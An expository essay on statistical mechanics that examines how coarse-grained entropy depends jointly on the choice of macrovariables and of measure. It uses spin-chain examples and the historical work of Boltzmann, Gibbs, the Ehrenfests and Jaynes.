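# The circularity between choosing macrovariables and choosing a probability measure in coarse-graining

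## How an entropy depends on both a choice of macrostates and a choice of measure

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a physical system with a rougher one. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so engineers and physicists work with its volume, pressure, temperature and perhaps a few other quantities instead of tracking each molecule. In the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann tied the entropy of such a system to the number of detailed arrangements that share the same rough description. His definition requires choosing how to group the detailed arrangements and how to determine the size of each group.

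Neither the choice of macrostates nor the choice of measure is obviously forced, and people who defend one often rely on the other. To argue that temperature is the natural quantity for describing a gas, they typically start from a probability distribution over the molecules' arrangements and show that temperature captures what matters under that distribution. But physicists usually write down such a distribution with energy and temperature already in mind, so the reasoning may be circular. Some circular arguments of this kind are empty, while others rule out nearly every choice, and we need some definitions to tell them apart.

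### Microstates, macrostates and their sizes

The microstate of a system is its complete specification. For a gas of N point particles, it consists of every particle's position and velocity, 6N numbers in all, and physicists represent it as a point in a 6N-dimensional phase space. A macrovariable is a function of the microstate that takes the same value on many microstates. A simple example, from *Entropy growth during free expansion of an ideal gas* (Chakraborti, Dhar and colleagues, 2021), is the number of particles in the left half of the box. Its values divide phase space into non-overlapping sets, one for each number from 0 to N. This division is called a partition, and each set is a macrostate.

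A measure is a rule that assigns a size or a probability to each set of microstates. For a gas the usual choice is plain volume in phase space. The Boltzmann entropy of a system in microstate X is then

S(X) = k ln μ(Γ(X)),

where Γ(X) is the macrostate that contains X, μ is the measure and k is Boltzmann's constant. All entropies below are in units of k.

Suppose the box holds 100 particles. The macrostate with all of them on the left takes up one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the available volume, about 8 × 10⁻³¹, while the even split takes up about 8 per cent. The difference in entropy is about 66.8. If someone removes a wall that kept the particles on the left, the gas drifts towards the even split, because the particles are split almost evenly in nearly all of phase space. In a macroscopic system the imbalance is far greater. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy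 in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, say that the equilibrium macrostate usually takes up more than 99.99 per cent of the volume, and that the remainder shrinks exponentially as the number of particles grows.

The formula does not specify the macrovariables. In *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*, Chen (2020) lists the measure and the macrostates as separate ingredients of Boltzmann's account, and the macrostates come "with a choice of macro-variables". Chen adds that the macrostates' boundaries stay vague until someone fixes how finely to divide each variable.

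The choice of macrostates affects how entropy grows. Chakraborti and colleagues simulated ten million non-interacting particles escaping from the left half of a one-dimensional box, and computed the entropy of the expanding gas for two sets of macrostates, using the same dynamics and volume measure. They defined the first set by the number of particles in each small cell of position and velocity, and the second by the mass, momentum and energy in each short stretch of the box. The entropy rose steadily to its maximum with the second set, but with the first it rose more slowly as the velocity cells were made narrower, and oscillated slightly near its maximum.

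Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, gives a practical example. A box of air has one entropy function if it has an ordinary piston and another if it has two pistons with filters, one permeable to oxygen and one to nitrogen, because the surroundings can then act on the two gases separately. According to *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, there are as many entropies as there are sets of macroscopic variables, and the familiar thermodynamic entropy belongs to one particular set. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) adds that the macrovariables alone do not fix an entropy, since one must also specify the microstates. *What Is a Macrostate?* raises a further question about partitions: "why is one such partition better than another?"

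### A row of spins

The dependence can be calculated exactly for a row of 1,000 spins. Each spin is either up or down, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ microstates, each a list of 1,000 ups and downs. A uniform measure counts every microstate as one. The most familiar macrovariable is the total magnetisation, the number of up-spins minus the number of down-spins. The macrostate with n up-spins contains C(1000, n) microstates, the number of ways to choose n of the 1,000 spins. *Thermodynamics Reconstructed from Information Theory* (Tsuruyama, 2025) uses this grouping to illustrate macrostate sizes unrelated to volume in ordinary space.

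The alternating microstate (up, down, up, down, ...) has 500 up-spins, so it belongs to the largest macrostate. Its entropy is ln C(1000, 500), about 689.5.

We can instead use the staggered magnetisation as the macrovariable, which we find by flipping every second spin on paper and counting the up-spins. Only the alternating pattern becomes all up after the flip, so it is alone in its macrostate and its entropy is ln 1 = 0. The microstate and the uniform measure are the same as before.

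| Microstate | Entropy, grouping by total magnetisation | Entropy, grouping by staggered magnetisation |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating up and down | 689.5 | 0 |
| All up | 0 | 689.5 |
| Typical result of 1,000 fair coin tosses | about 689 | about 689 |

Physicists use staggered magnetisation in practice. In *The critical temperature of the 2D-Ising model through Deep Learning Autoencoders* (2019), it is the relevant order parameter for an antiferromagnet, a material in which neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. A perfectly alternating pattern of spins has zero ordinary magnetisation but is completely ordered.

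In the coin-toss row of the table, a random pattern has close to 500 up-spins both before and after the flip, so the two partitions give nearly the same entropy for the vast majority of microstates. The entropies differ greatly only for rare microstates. But rare microstates, such as a gas packed into half its box, are the ones from which entropy can rise substantially.

Goldstein and colleagues concede that there is freedom in deciding which microstates look macroscopically alike, but argue that this arbitrariness matters less as the number of particles grows. The spin row supports them on the choice of how finely to group by magnetisation. If all counts from 450 to 550 are lumped together, the alternating pattern's entropy rises only from 689.5 to 693.1. The choice between magnetisation and staggered magnetisation has a much larger effect. Lumping together all staggered counts within 50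 of the maximum raises the pattern's entropy from 0 to about 196, but the entropies under the two variables still differ by nearly 500. For exact counts and an even number N of spins, the difference is close to N ln 2 − ½ ln(πN/2), so it grows with the system, and the difference per spin approaches ln 2. Goldstein and colleagues have reasonable choices in mind, so their argument depends heavily on which choices count as reasonable.

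Rovelli's argument suggests that it is easy to find a macrovariable that assigns low entropy to an ordinary microstate. Suppose many balls are moving in a box, and we colour the ones that are in the right half at an arbitrarily chosen moment. The average position of the coloured balls is a macrovariable, and relative to it the system has low entropy at that moment, however ordinary its microstate was.

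### The same macrostates under another measure

The measure is as much a choice as the partition, but it is easier to overlook because a uniform measure doesn't look like a choice. Bai, Šafránek and colleagues (2023), in *Observational entropy with general quantum priors*, show that the standard coarse-grained entropy implicitly assumes a uniform prior, under which all microstates are equally likely. Macrostates enter the formula through their volumes only because of this assumption. Schindler, Strasberg and colleagues (2025), in *Unification of observational entropy with maximum entropy principles*, make the prior explicit by writing entropy as a function of the system's state, the measurement that defines the macrostates, and a prior. They describe the measurement and the prior as "two separate concepts".

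In Tsuruyama's version the entropy is

S = −Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / τ(y)].

The sum runs over the macrostates y, p(y) is the probability that the system is in y, and τ(y) is the size of y under a reference measure τ. If the system is certain to be in one macrostate y, the sum reduces to ln τ(y), which is Boltzmann's formula.

Doubling τ everywhere adds ln 2 to every entropy and so doesn't affect comparisons between macrostates, but reweighting the microstates unevenly can reverse which of two macrostates has more entropy. For example, we can keep the partition by total magnetisation but replace the uniform measure with one under which each spin is independently up with probability 0.9. The macrostate with 500 up-spins has about 368 more entropy than the one with 900 under the uniform measure, but about 511 less under the tilted measure. The macrostate containing the alternating pattern, which was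 the largest under the uniform measure, now has a probability below 10⁻²²³.

### Two rules that feed each other

How could a measure favour some macrovariables over others? One family of answers uses two notions from probability theory. The mutual information between two variables X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

with the sum over all pairs of values. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the other, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z) for every value z, so that for someone who already knows Z, learning X adds nothing about Y.

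If a gas is in equilibrium at an unknown temperature, two distant chunks of it carry information about each other, because fast molecules in one suggest that the gas is hot and that molecules in the other are fast too. Given the temperature, the chunks are independent. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use this example in *Natural Latents* to illustrate what they call a natural latent. This is a variable given which the parts of a system are independent, and which an observer can recover from any one part, though many distributions have no such variable.

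In a similar example with the row of spins, a fair coin is tossed once, and each spin is then up with probability 0.9 if the coin lands heads or 0.1 if it lands tails. Someone who sees only the left half of the row can infer the toss from the number of up-spins, with practically no chance of error, and so can predict roughly how many up-spins the right half has. The mutual information between the halves is almost exactly ln 2, the information in one coin toss. Given the toss, the halves are independent, so under this measure the magnetisation of one half contains the information that half gives about the other.

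A small change to the measure switches which of the two macrovariables is informative about the coin. On heads, the odd-numbered spins are now up with probability 0.9 and the even-numbered ones with probability 0.1; on tails, these probabilities are swapped. The mutual information is the same as before. But the ordinary magnetisation of either half now has the same distribution after heads as after tails, so it carries no information about the coin, while the result can be inferred almost perfectly from the staggered magnetisation.

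So a rule, F, can take a measure and return the macrovariables that matter under it. A rule in the opposite direction, G, takes macrovariables and returns a measure. The best-known rule of this kind returns the maximum entropy distribution, which is the most spread-out distribution, relative to a reference measure, among those with given averages of chosen functions. Schindler and colleagues obtain their priors in this way. For a single constrained quantity X, the density relative to the reference measure is proportional to e^(−λX), with λ chosen to give the required average. If the reference measure on the spin row is uniform and the required average is 900 up-spins, the rule returns the earlier tilted measure, in which each spin is independently up with probability 0.9.

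V denotes a choice of macrovariables, or equally the partition they define, and μ denotes a measure. A self-consistent pair is a fixed point of the rules F and G, meaning that V = F(μ) and μ = G(V).

### When a circle is empty

In ordinary algebra, the pair of equations y = f(x) and x = g(y) looks circular because each gives one unknown in terms of the other. Substituting the first into the second gives x = g(f(x)), so how much the pair settles about x and y depends on the combined function g(f(x)).

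If g is the inverse of f, the two rules form a degenerate circle, in which the second only restates the first and they don't single out any value of x. The equation x = g(f(x)) becomes x = x. For example, every number x solves the pair y = 2x and x = y/2, because the second equation is the first one rearranged.

If we replace the second equation with x = 3 − y, then x = 3 − 2x, and the only solution is x = 1, y = 2. These equations are as circular in form as the previous two, but they determine both unknowns. The equations y = x² and x = y have two solutions, x = 0 and x = 1, while y = x + 1 and x = y + 1 have none. For smooth functions of one variable, a solution is isolated, with no others arbitrarily close to it, if the slope of g(f(x)) there differs from 1. A reply in the comments on *natural latents the concepts*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the same distinction to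 answer a charge of circularity.

In an intermediate case, a pair of rules for macrovariables and measures might exclude some partitions but accept a continuum of others. Similarly, the equations y = x² and x = √y both hold for every x that is zero or positive and for no negative x, so they exclude negative values but don't determine x any further.

A circle is degenerate if G inserts the macrovariables V into the formula for the measure and F just extracts them again. Every choice of V then passes, so passing is no evidence for a favoured choice. It can be evidence if F applies a test of its own.

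### Existence, uniqueness and selection

For any proposed pair of rules, we need to ask separately whether a self-consistent choice of macrostates and measure exists, whether it is the only one, and, if there are several, whether something other than the two rules has to select among them.

There may be no self-consistent pair that contains the macrovariable one hoped to justify. Let F return the coarsest macrovariable that makes the two halves of the spin row independent, and let G be the maximum entropy rule with a uniform reference measure. If we start with magnetisation and an average of 900 up-spins, G returns the tilted measure. The spins are already independent under that measure, so F returns a constant, which puts all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ microstates into one macrostate. G then returns the uniform measure, from which F returns the constant again. The constant and the uniform measure form a self-consistent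 pair, but the pair is useless and doesn't include magnetisation.

Suppose instead that some other pair of rules does make magnetisation self-consistent with a measure. The self-consistent pair of partition and measure may still not be unique. Flipping every second spin turns each microstate into another and turns the partition by magnetisation into the partition by staggered magnetisation. Many rules commute with this flip, meaning that flipping before applying the rule gives the same result as flipping afterwards. Examples are the test for independent halves and the maximum entropy rule with a uniform reference measure. If both F and G commute with the flip, then flipping both members of a self-consistent pair produces another self-consistent pair, so magnetisation is self-consistent with some measure if and only if staggered magnetisation is.

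Choosing between the magnetisation and the staggered magnetisation requires something that changes when every other spin is flipped, and the energy of the spins is an obvious candidate. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way in a ferromagnet and opposite ways in an antiferromagnet. *Coherent and dissipative dynamics at quantum phase transitions* (2021) uses this flip to convert an antiferromagnetic chain into a ferromagnetic one, which turns the staggered magnetisation into the ordinary magnetisation. Knowing which material is being studied gives a physicist a reason to prefer one macrovariable, which the uniform measure over the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns and rules that the flip leaves unchanged cannot provide. The energy function is neither a partition nor a measure, so it comes from outside the circle, though a physicist who has already used it to write down the measure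 may not notice this.

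## 1877 to 1912: Boltzmann's cells, Gibbs's averaging and the volume measure

In 1877, when Boltzmann first calculated an entropy by counting, he had to decide which arrangements of a gas to treat as equally likely. His first choice gave the wrong distribution of speeds for molecules in three dimensions, and he corrected it in the same paper. The calculation is available in English in Sharp and Matschinsky (2015), *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann’s Paper “On the Relationship between the Second Fundamental Theorem ...”*.

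### Seven molecules with seven units of energy

Boltzmann began with a fictitious gas whose molecules can only have kinetic energies of 0, ε, 2ε and so on. He used the word complexion for a list of every molecule's energy, which is the microstate of this simplified gas. A state distribution records only how many molecules have each energy, so it is a macrostate. If w₀ of the n molecules have no energy, w₁ have energy ε, and so on, the number of complexions in the state distribution is

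P = n! / (w₀! w₁! w₂! ...).

Seven molecules with a total energy of 7ε have 1,716 complexions, which fall into 15 state distributions. The largest contains 420 complexions, in which three molecules have no energy, two have ε, one has 2ε and one has 3ε. Boltzmann identified the largest state distribution with thermal equilibrium. He pictured an urn with equal numbers of slips marked 0 to 7. Someone draws one slip for each molecule and discards every set of seven that doesn't add up to 7, so all complexions turn up equally often.

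Later in the paper Boltzmann tried another urn, which contains one ball for each molecule. Someone draws a ball, gives one unit of energy to the corresponding molecule, returns the ball, and repeats this until the energy runs out. The complexions and state distributions are the same as before, but the complexions are no longer equally likely. Seven draws can give every molecule one unit in 7! = 5,040 different orders, whereas only one sequence of draws gives all seven units to the first molecule. For the seven-molecule gas, the change of urn moves the most probable state distribution:

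| Energies of the seven molecules, in units of ε | Complexions | Probability with slips | Probability with balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 420 | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 210 | 12.2% | 32.1% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.06% | 0.6% |

Boltzmann wrote that the second urn looks very plausible at first glance. He tested this proposed measure against the distribution found in thermal equilibrium, which he and Maxwell had already derived from the mechanics of collisions, and rejected it because its most probable distribution was different.

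### Equal steps of energy and equal steps of velocity

Boltzmann maximised P for a large number of molecules, holding their number and total energy fixed. The solution is a geometric series, in which each step up in energy multiplies the number of molecules by the same factor. As the steps shrink, the number of molecules with energy between x and x + dx becomes proportional to e^(−hx) dx, where 1/h is the mean energy.

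The problem appears when we convert energies into speeds. A molecule of mass m and speed ω has energy x = mω²/2, so dx = mω dω, and the number of molecules with speeds near ω is proportional to e^(−hmω²/2) ω dω. Boltzmann pointed out that this formula is correct for elastic disks moving in a plane, but that for spheres moving in space the factor ω before dω should be ω².

His remedy was to relabel the slips. Each slip now carries the three components of a velocity, and every small box of size du dv dw has the same number of slips. Speeds between ω and ω + dω fill a spherical shell of volume 4πω² dω, which supplies the missing power of ω. In terms of energy, the volume of the shell is proportional to √x dx, so equal steps of energy leave out a factor of √x. (In the translation, Boltzmann asks for equal numbers of slips in intervals of width √x dx. Taken literally, that inverts the factor,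 because intervals with equal shares of the volume have widths proportional to 1/√x.)

The resulting distributions are quite different even when they have the same mean energy μ. The table also includes equal steps of speed, which are correct for molecules moving along a line.

| Equal numbers of slips for equal steps of | Density of energies proportional to | Molecules with less than a tenth of the mean energy | Molecules with more than three times the mean energy |
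|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | e^(−x/μ) | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Speed | x^(−1/2) e^(−x/2μ) | 24.8% | 8.3% |
| Velocity components | x^(1/2) e^(−3x/2μ) | 4.0% | 2.9% |

Energy is a suitable variable for dividing up the molecules, provided the bands are weighted correctly. If band s has weight g_s, the weighted number of complexions is n! times the product of g_s^(w_s)/w_s! over all bands, and the most probable w_s is proportional to g_s e^(−hsε). Weights proportional to √x give the correct distribution. Boltzmann's mistake, which he made deliberately to keep the first calculation simple, was therefore in the measure. Giving every cell the same weight is already a choice of measure, and that measure depends on the variable used to draw the cells.

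Boltzmann had met the same factor before. Brown and Myrvold (2018), in *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its limitations, and the birth of (fully) statistical mechanics*, note that his 1872 density of molecules was a function of kinetic energy, which made his formula for the quantity later known as H slightly more complicated. The complication is a division by √x inside the logarithm. With the sign reversed, and apart from a constant, the formula is

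−∫ f(x) ln [f(x) / √x] dx,

which has the same form as the entropy −Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/τ(y)] in the previous section, with √x dx as the size of an energy band. The corresponding formula of 1877 is Ω = −∫ f ln f du dv dw. It shows no reference measure, because boxes of equal size in the velocity components all have the same weight.

Boltzmann called Ω the permutability measure. He showed that two-thirds of Ω equals the thermodynamic entropy of a gas in equilibrium, up to a constant, if the temperature stands for the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004), he never wrote down the formula S = k log W that appears on his tombstone.

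### What Liouville's theorem settles

Boltzmann also had a mechanical argument for the velocity boxes, which didn't depend on knowing the answer. Suppose a group of molecules starts in a small region of positions and velocities. As the molecules move under whatever forces act on them, the region changes its location and shape but keeps its volume. This is an instance of Liouville's theorem, which holds for any system that obeys Hamilton's equations. If φ_t takes each microstate to the one it becomes after time t, and μ is volume in positions and momenta, then

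μ(φ_t(R)) = μ(R)

for every region R of phase space. The proof is short. Hamilton's equations make each position q change at the rate ∂H/∂p and each momentum p at the rate −∂H/∂q, where H is the energy as a function of the microstate. The divergence of this flow is a sum of terms ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q, all of which are zero, so the flow neither compresses nor expands any region. Kalogeropoulos (2021), in *Coarse-graining and symplectic non-squeezing*, adds that the theorem gives no information about the region's shape.

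The requirement that the measure be invariant excludes equal weights for equal steps of energy only if the molecules collide with one another. Relative to volume, those weights have a density proportional to 1/√x for each molecule, where x is the molecule's energy, and the densities of different molecules multiply. If the molecules only bounce off fixed walls, each keeps its own energy, so the product stays constant and the measure is invariant, as volume is. A collision between two molecules preserves the sum of their energies but generally changes the product, so the measure is no longer invariant. Boltzmann therefore needed the collisions as well as Liouville's theorem to rule out this weighting.

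Volume multiplied by a function g of the microstate is an invariant measure if g stays constant as the system moves. For an isolated gas, g can be any non-negative function of the total energy and any other conserved quantities. In 1871, Boltzmann's *Einige allgemeine Sätze über Wärmegleichgewicht* connected his theorems on gases with Carl Jacobi's principle of the last multiplier, a method for solving differential equations. A last multiplier is the density of an invariant measure, and the ratio of two of them is always a conserved quantity, so the freedom to choose g was already part of the mathematics Boltzmann was using.

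This freedom matters for some partitions and not for others. If the row of 1,000 spins evolves by a fixed sequence of swaps between neighbouring spins, each swap rearranges the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ microstates among themselves, so the uniform measure is invariant. Swaps also preserve the number of up-spins, so the tilted measure from the previous section, with its 0.9 chance of up for each spin, is invariant too. If we group microstates by total magnetisation, which macrostates are large depends strongly on the measure. But the system never leaves its macrostate, so the choice of measure doesn't affect whether its entropy rises.

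The staggered magnetisation does change under the swaps. If we count up-spins after flipping every second spin, the macrostate with 500 has about 20 more entropy than the one with 600 under the uniform measure, and about 54 more under the tilted measure. Both answers are consistent with the dynamics. A physicist can stop the remaining choice of g from affecting entropy differences by including the conserved quantities among the macrovariables. Then g is constant on each macrostate and adds the same amount to the entropy of every macrostate the system can reach. Physicists do this when they confine a gas to a shell of nearly constant energy, but they are then relying on the choice of partition to make the choice of measure harmless.

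### Gibbs's averages

Josiah Willard Gibbs, whose book on statistical mechanics appeared in 1902, worked with an ensemble, an imaginary collection of copies of a system in different microstates. If ρ is the density of the ensemble in phase space, its Gibbs entropy is

S[ρ] = −∫ ρ ln ρ dμ.

This entropy cannot change under Hamilton's equations, because the flow carries the values of ρ around phase space without altering them, and by Liouville's theorem the regions on which ρ takes each value keep their volumes. But the thermodynamic entropy of a gas rises when the gas expands into empty space. McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes’ views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, describes how Gibbs devoted much of his twelfth chapter to this conflict.

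Gibbs compared the ensemble to coloured liquid. If a rotating cylinder of liquid starts with one black quarter and three white quarters, and layers at different distances from the axis turn at different rates, the black sector winds into an ever thinner spiral. Every drop remains either black or white, but the contents of any small fixed region approach one part black to three parts white. If we treat the black liquid as a probability density and average it over small fixed regions, the entropy of the averaged density rises by an amount that approaches ln 4, or about 1.39.

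Gibbs noticed that this depends on keeping the regions fixed. If the regions move and deform with the liquid, each always contains the same drops, and its average never changes. The order of limits also matters. If we fix the size of the regions, however small, and stir for ever, the mixture becomes uniform, but if we stir for a finite time and then shrink the regions, we recover the unmixed liquid. If the liquid rotates like a rigid body, the colours never mix.

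Gibbs averages the density over fixed regions of finite size, and stirring is enough to even out those averages. McGlynn objects that stirring alone cannot truly mix the liquid, because without diffusion the density at a point moving with the liquid never changes. This is correct about the fine-grained density but does not apply to Gibbs's averages.

### Averaging cannot lower the entropy

Coarse-graining a density replaces it in each cell A with its average over that cell. If |A| is the volume of A and p(A) = ∫_A ρ dμ is its probability, the coarse-grained density is ρ̃ = p(A)/|A| throughout A. Gibbs used small cells of equal size, but the cells can also be Boltzmann's macrostates, as in Xing (2017), *Definitions and Evolutions of Statistical Entropy for Hamiltonian Systems*. The entropy of ρ̃ is never less than that of ρ, and the proof takes three steps.

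1. Since ln ρ̃ is constant on each cell, and ρ and ρ̃ give each cell the same probability, ∫ ρ̃ ln ρ̃ dμ = ∫ ρ ln ρ̃ dμ.
2. Therefore S[ρ̃] − S[ρ] = ∫ ρ ln (ρ/ρ̃) dμ.
3. For every positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1. Setting t = ρ̃/ρ wherever ρ is positive gives ∫ ρ ln (ρ̃/ρ) dμ ≤ ∫ ρ̃ dμ − ∫ ρ dμ = 0, so the difference in the second step is zero or positive.

Equality holds only if ρ was already constant within each cell, apart from sets of zero volume.

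Combined with Liouville's theorem, this gives a limited version of the second law. Suppose ρ is constant within each cell at time 0, so that its fine-grained and coarse-grained entropies are equal. The fine-grained entropy stays constant and the coarse-grained entropy is never lower, so at any later time the coarse-grained entropy is at least its initial value. It may still fall between one later time and another, and the same argument shows that it was also at least its time-0 value at earlier times. Xing derives a steady increase only by also assuming that the dynamics mixes locally.

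The proof requires only that each cell have a definite, finite volume greater than zero. It works for cells drawn at random, and for any other finite reference measure in place of volume. On the spin row, for instance, the tilted distribution has an entropy of about 325.1. Its probabilities depend only on the number of up-spins, so averaging within the macrostates of total magnetisation leaves it unchanged. Averaging within the macrostates of staggered magnetisation raises the entropy to about 693.0, nearly the maximum possible. If spins are instead up with probability 0.9 at odd-numbered sites and 0.1 at even-numbered ones, the two results are swapped.

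The inequality holds for every partition, so an increase in entropy under averaging is no evidence for either of these two. The size of the increase depends on the partition and measures how much of the distribution's detail the macrovariables fail to capture. It is zero for magnetisation here because the distribution was already written in terms of the number of up-spins.

### The Ehrenfests' account

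In a 1906 note, *Bemerkung zur Theorie der Entropiezunahme in der »Statistischen Mechanik« von W. Gibbs*, the physicist Paul Ehrenfest and the mathematician Tatiana Ehrenfest observed that Gibbs's method departs completely from Boltzmann's. The mathematician Felix Klein later commissioned them to write an encyclopaedia article on statistical mechanics, translated into English as *The conceptual foundations of the statistical approach in mechanics* (Ehrenfest and Ehrenfest, 1959). MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, dates the original article to 1911, while other sources date it to 1912. According to *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (Frigg, 2008), present-day followers of Boltzmann start from the Ehrenfests' streamlined version of his 1877 account.

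In this version, we divide the phase space of a single molecule into small cells of equal volume v, and record how many molecules are in each. Every such record corresponds to a region in the phase space of the whole gas, with volume

vⁿ n! / (w₁! w₂! w₃! ...).

So Boltzmann's number of complexions is proportional to a volume in phase space, and his count applies the measure in Liouville's theorem. This holds only because the cells have equal volume. If cell i has volume v_i, we have to replace vⁿ by the product of the v_i^(w_i), and the distribution with the most complexions may no longer have the largest volume.

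The Ehrenfests knew that equal weights were open to question. In his 1914 paper *Boltzmanns Entropie-Theorem*, Paul Ehrenfest asked which weight functions on a molecule's phase space are compatible with Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability. He said that a footnote to the encyclopaedia article had already posed essentially the same question. By then Max Planck and Peter Debye were using such counting arguments in quantum theory, so the choice of weights had become a practical matter.

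The Ehrenfests also invented a model in which both the macrostates and the measure are easy to see. Many point particles, called the wind, move across a plane at the same speed in four perpendicular directions. They pass through one another but bounce off fixed square obstacles, called the trees, which turn them through a right angle. The macrostate is the number of particles moving in each direction, f₁ to f₄.

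To calculate how these numbers change, the Ehrenfests assumed that the fraction of particles about to hit a given kind of tree face equals the fraction of the free area from which such hits occur. This amounts to spreading the particles within each macrostate uniformly over the area. If a fraction c of the particles moving in a given direction turns each way in a short interval, the new value of f₁ is

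f₁ + c(f₂ + f₄ − 2f₁),

with similar equations for the other directions. Starting with 700, 100, 100 and 100 particles and c = 0.1, the numbers become 580, 160, 100 and 160. The second and third numbers were equal and now differ by 60, which illustrates a correction by Brown and Myrvold. The Ehrenfests had inferred that the differences between the four numbers always shrink. Brown and Myrvold show that some can grow at first, but prove that the entropy −Σ f ln f never falls while the assumption holds. In this example it rises from about 0.94 to 1.13 per particle if the four numbers are expressed as fractions of the total.

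The Ehrenfests built the wind-tree model around four directions, so direction is an obvious way to group its particles. A real gas has no such short list of directions. Frigg still counts the justification of coarse-graining among the problems facing Boltzmann's approach, and Xing describes the choice of macroscopic variables as "hand-drawing a borderline between microscopic and macroscopic", on the grounds that people and their instruments cannot resolve molecular detail. Philosophers and physicists have disputed whether that makes entropy subjective. By 1912 physicists could justify weighting energy bands by √x from the mechanics of collisions, but neither Liouville's theorem nor Gibbs's inequality justified sorting molecules by energy in the first place.

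## 1957 to 1996: maximum entropy gives back whichever macrovariables it is given

The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, tried to derive statistical mechanics from a general rule of inference that treats energy as just a quantity whose average is known. He argued that we should choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that have the known averages, because it assumes nothing about the information we lack. On this view, the usual formulas for a gas are the best estimates possible from the available information, whether or not they agree with experiment. Jaynes's rule takes macrovariables and returns a measure, so it is the kind of rule the first section calls G.

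### Deriving the distribution

Let T(x) stand for a list of macrovariables T₁(x), ..., T_d(x), and t for the averages they must have. We look for the distribution p that maximises

S[p] = −Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / m(x)],

where m is a reference measure, subject to Σ p(x) T(x) = t and Σ p(x) = 1. We attach a multiplier λᵢ to each average and λ₀ to the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

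−ln [p(x) / m(x)] − 1 + λ₀ + λ·T(x) = 0.

Here λ·T is short for λ₁T₁ + ... + λ_dT_d. The solution is

p(x) = m(x) e^(λ·T(x)) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = Σ m(x) e^(λ·T(x)).

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and we choose λ to give the averages t. To check that p maximizes the entropy, let q be any other distribution with the same averages. Since ln (p/m) = λ·T − ln Z, the average of ln (p/m) is the same under q as under p, so S[p] − S[q] = Σ q ln (q/p). This sum is never negative, by the same inequality that showed that averaging over cells cannot lower the entropy. If the only macrovariable is energy, p is Gibbs's canonical distribution, and λ is −1 divided by the product of k and the temperature.

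The derivation does not determine the reference density m. If we omit m and maximise −∫ p ln p for a continuous variable, the answer depends on which variable we use, just as Boltzmann's result depended on whether he divided energy or velocity into equal steps. *About the maximum entropy principle in non equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2015) describes the rule's success in equilibrium physics as a "fortunate coincidence" that comes from using the right coordinates. Jaynes later added m, which removes this dependence, but we then have to choose m.

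### Why the circle is degenerate

The formula for p defines a whole family of distributions, one for each λ, which statisticians call an exponential family. Suppose someone knows the family and sees the microstate, but doesn't know λ. A sufficient statistic for λ is a summary of the microstate that keeps everything the microstate can tell them about λ. In precise terms, the distribution of x given the summary must not depend on λ. T passes this test, because for a microstate x with T(x) = t,

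p(x | t) = m(x) e^(λ·t) / Σ m(y) e^(λ·t) = m(x) / Σ m(y),

where the sums run over all microstates y with T(y) = t. The factor e^(λ·t) cancels. Within each macrostate only the reference measure is left, which for a uniform m is Boltzmann's assumption that the microstates of a macrostate are equally likely.

No coarser summary will do. Two microstates x and y give the same information about λ only if the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every λ. The ratio is

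[m(x) / m(y)] e^(λ·(T(x) − T(y))),

and if λ can take any value, this is constant only when T(x) = T(y). A minimal sufficient statistic is one that groups together all the microstates that are equally informative in this sense, so here it groups them exactly as T does.

Let F be the rule that takes a family of distributions and returns its minimal sufficient statistic. Then F(G(T)) gives the partition by T for every T and every positive m. For instance, T could be the number of up-spins at the prime-numbered sites of a row of 1,000. There are 168 such sites, so T partitions the configurations into 169 macrostates, and applying G and then F returns the same partition. The circle is therefore degenerate, and the fact that energy is a sufficient statistic for the canonical distribution is no reason to prefer energy, because any other function would be sufficient for the distribution built from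 it.

Having sufficient statistics and maximising entropy are often listed as separate merits of exponential families. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) notes that statisticians value the families for both. *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008) gives a stricter condition, that maximum entropy is reliable only if the averages belong to a sufficient statistic of the true model. This condition can fail, but checking it requires knowing the true distribution, which the two rules don't provide.

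G also needs more than a partition. The number of up-spins n and its square n² group microstates identically. But fixing the average of n gives the measure e^(λn), under which spins are independent, while fixing the average of n² gives e^(λn²), under which they are dependent. If λ is set in each case so that n is typically about 900, the standard deviation of n is 9.5 under the first measure and 10.7 under the second. Caticha (2012) defends maximum entropy in *Entropic Inference*, but accepts that constraining the average energy rather than the average squared energy needs its own argument about thermal equilibrium.

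### The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

In the 1930s three mathematicians found a converse. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Georges Darmois published a version in 1935, about a year before Edwin Pitman and Bernard Koopman. Let x₁, ..., x_n be independent observations from the same distribution p(x | θ), where θ is unknown. Suppose that a fixed number of continuous functions of the data is sufficient for θ, however large n becomes, and that the set of possible observations doesn't depend on θ. Then, under some technical conditions, the distributions form an exponential family,

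p(x | θ) = m(x) e^(λ(θ)·T(x)) / Z(θ),

and the sum T(x₁) + ... + T(x_n) is a sufficient statistic. *Sampling From A Manifold* (2012) states a version that starts from a given T. If T is locally Lipschitz, meaning that it has no jumps or infinitely steep slopes, and its sum is sufficient for some sample of two or more observations, the family is exponential.

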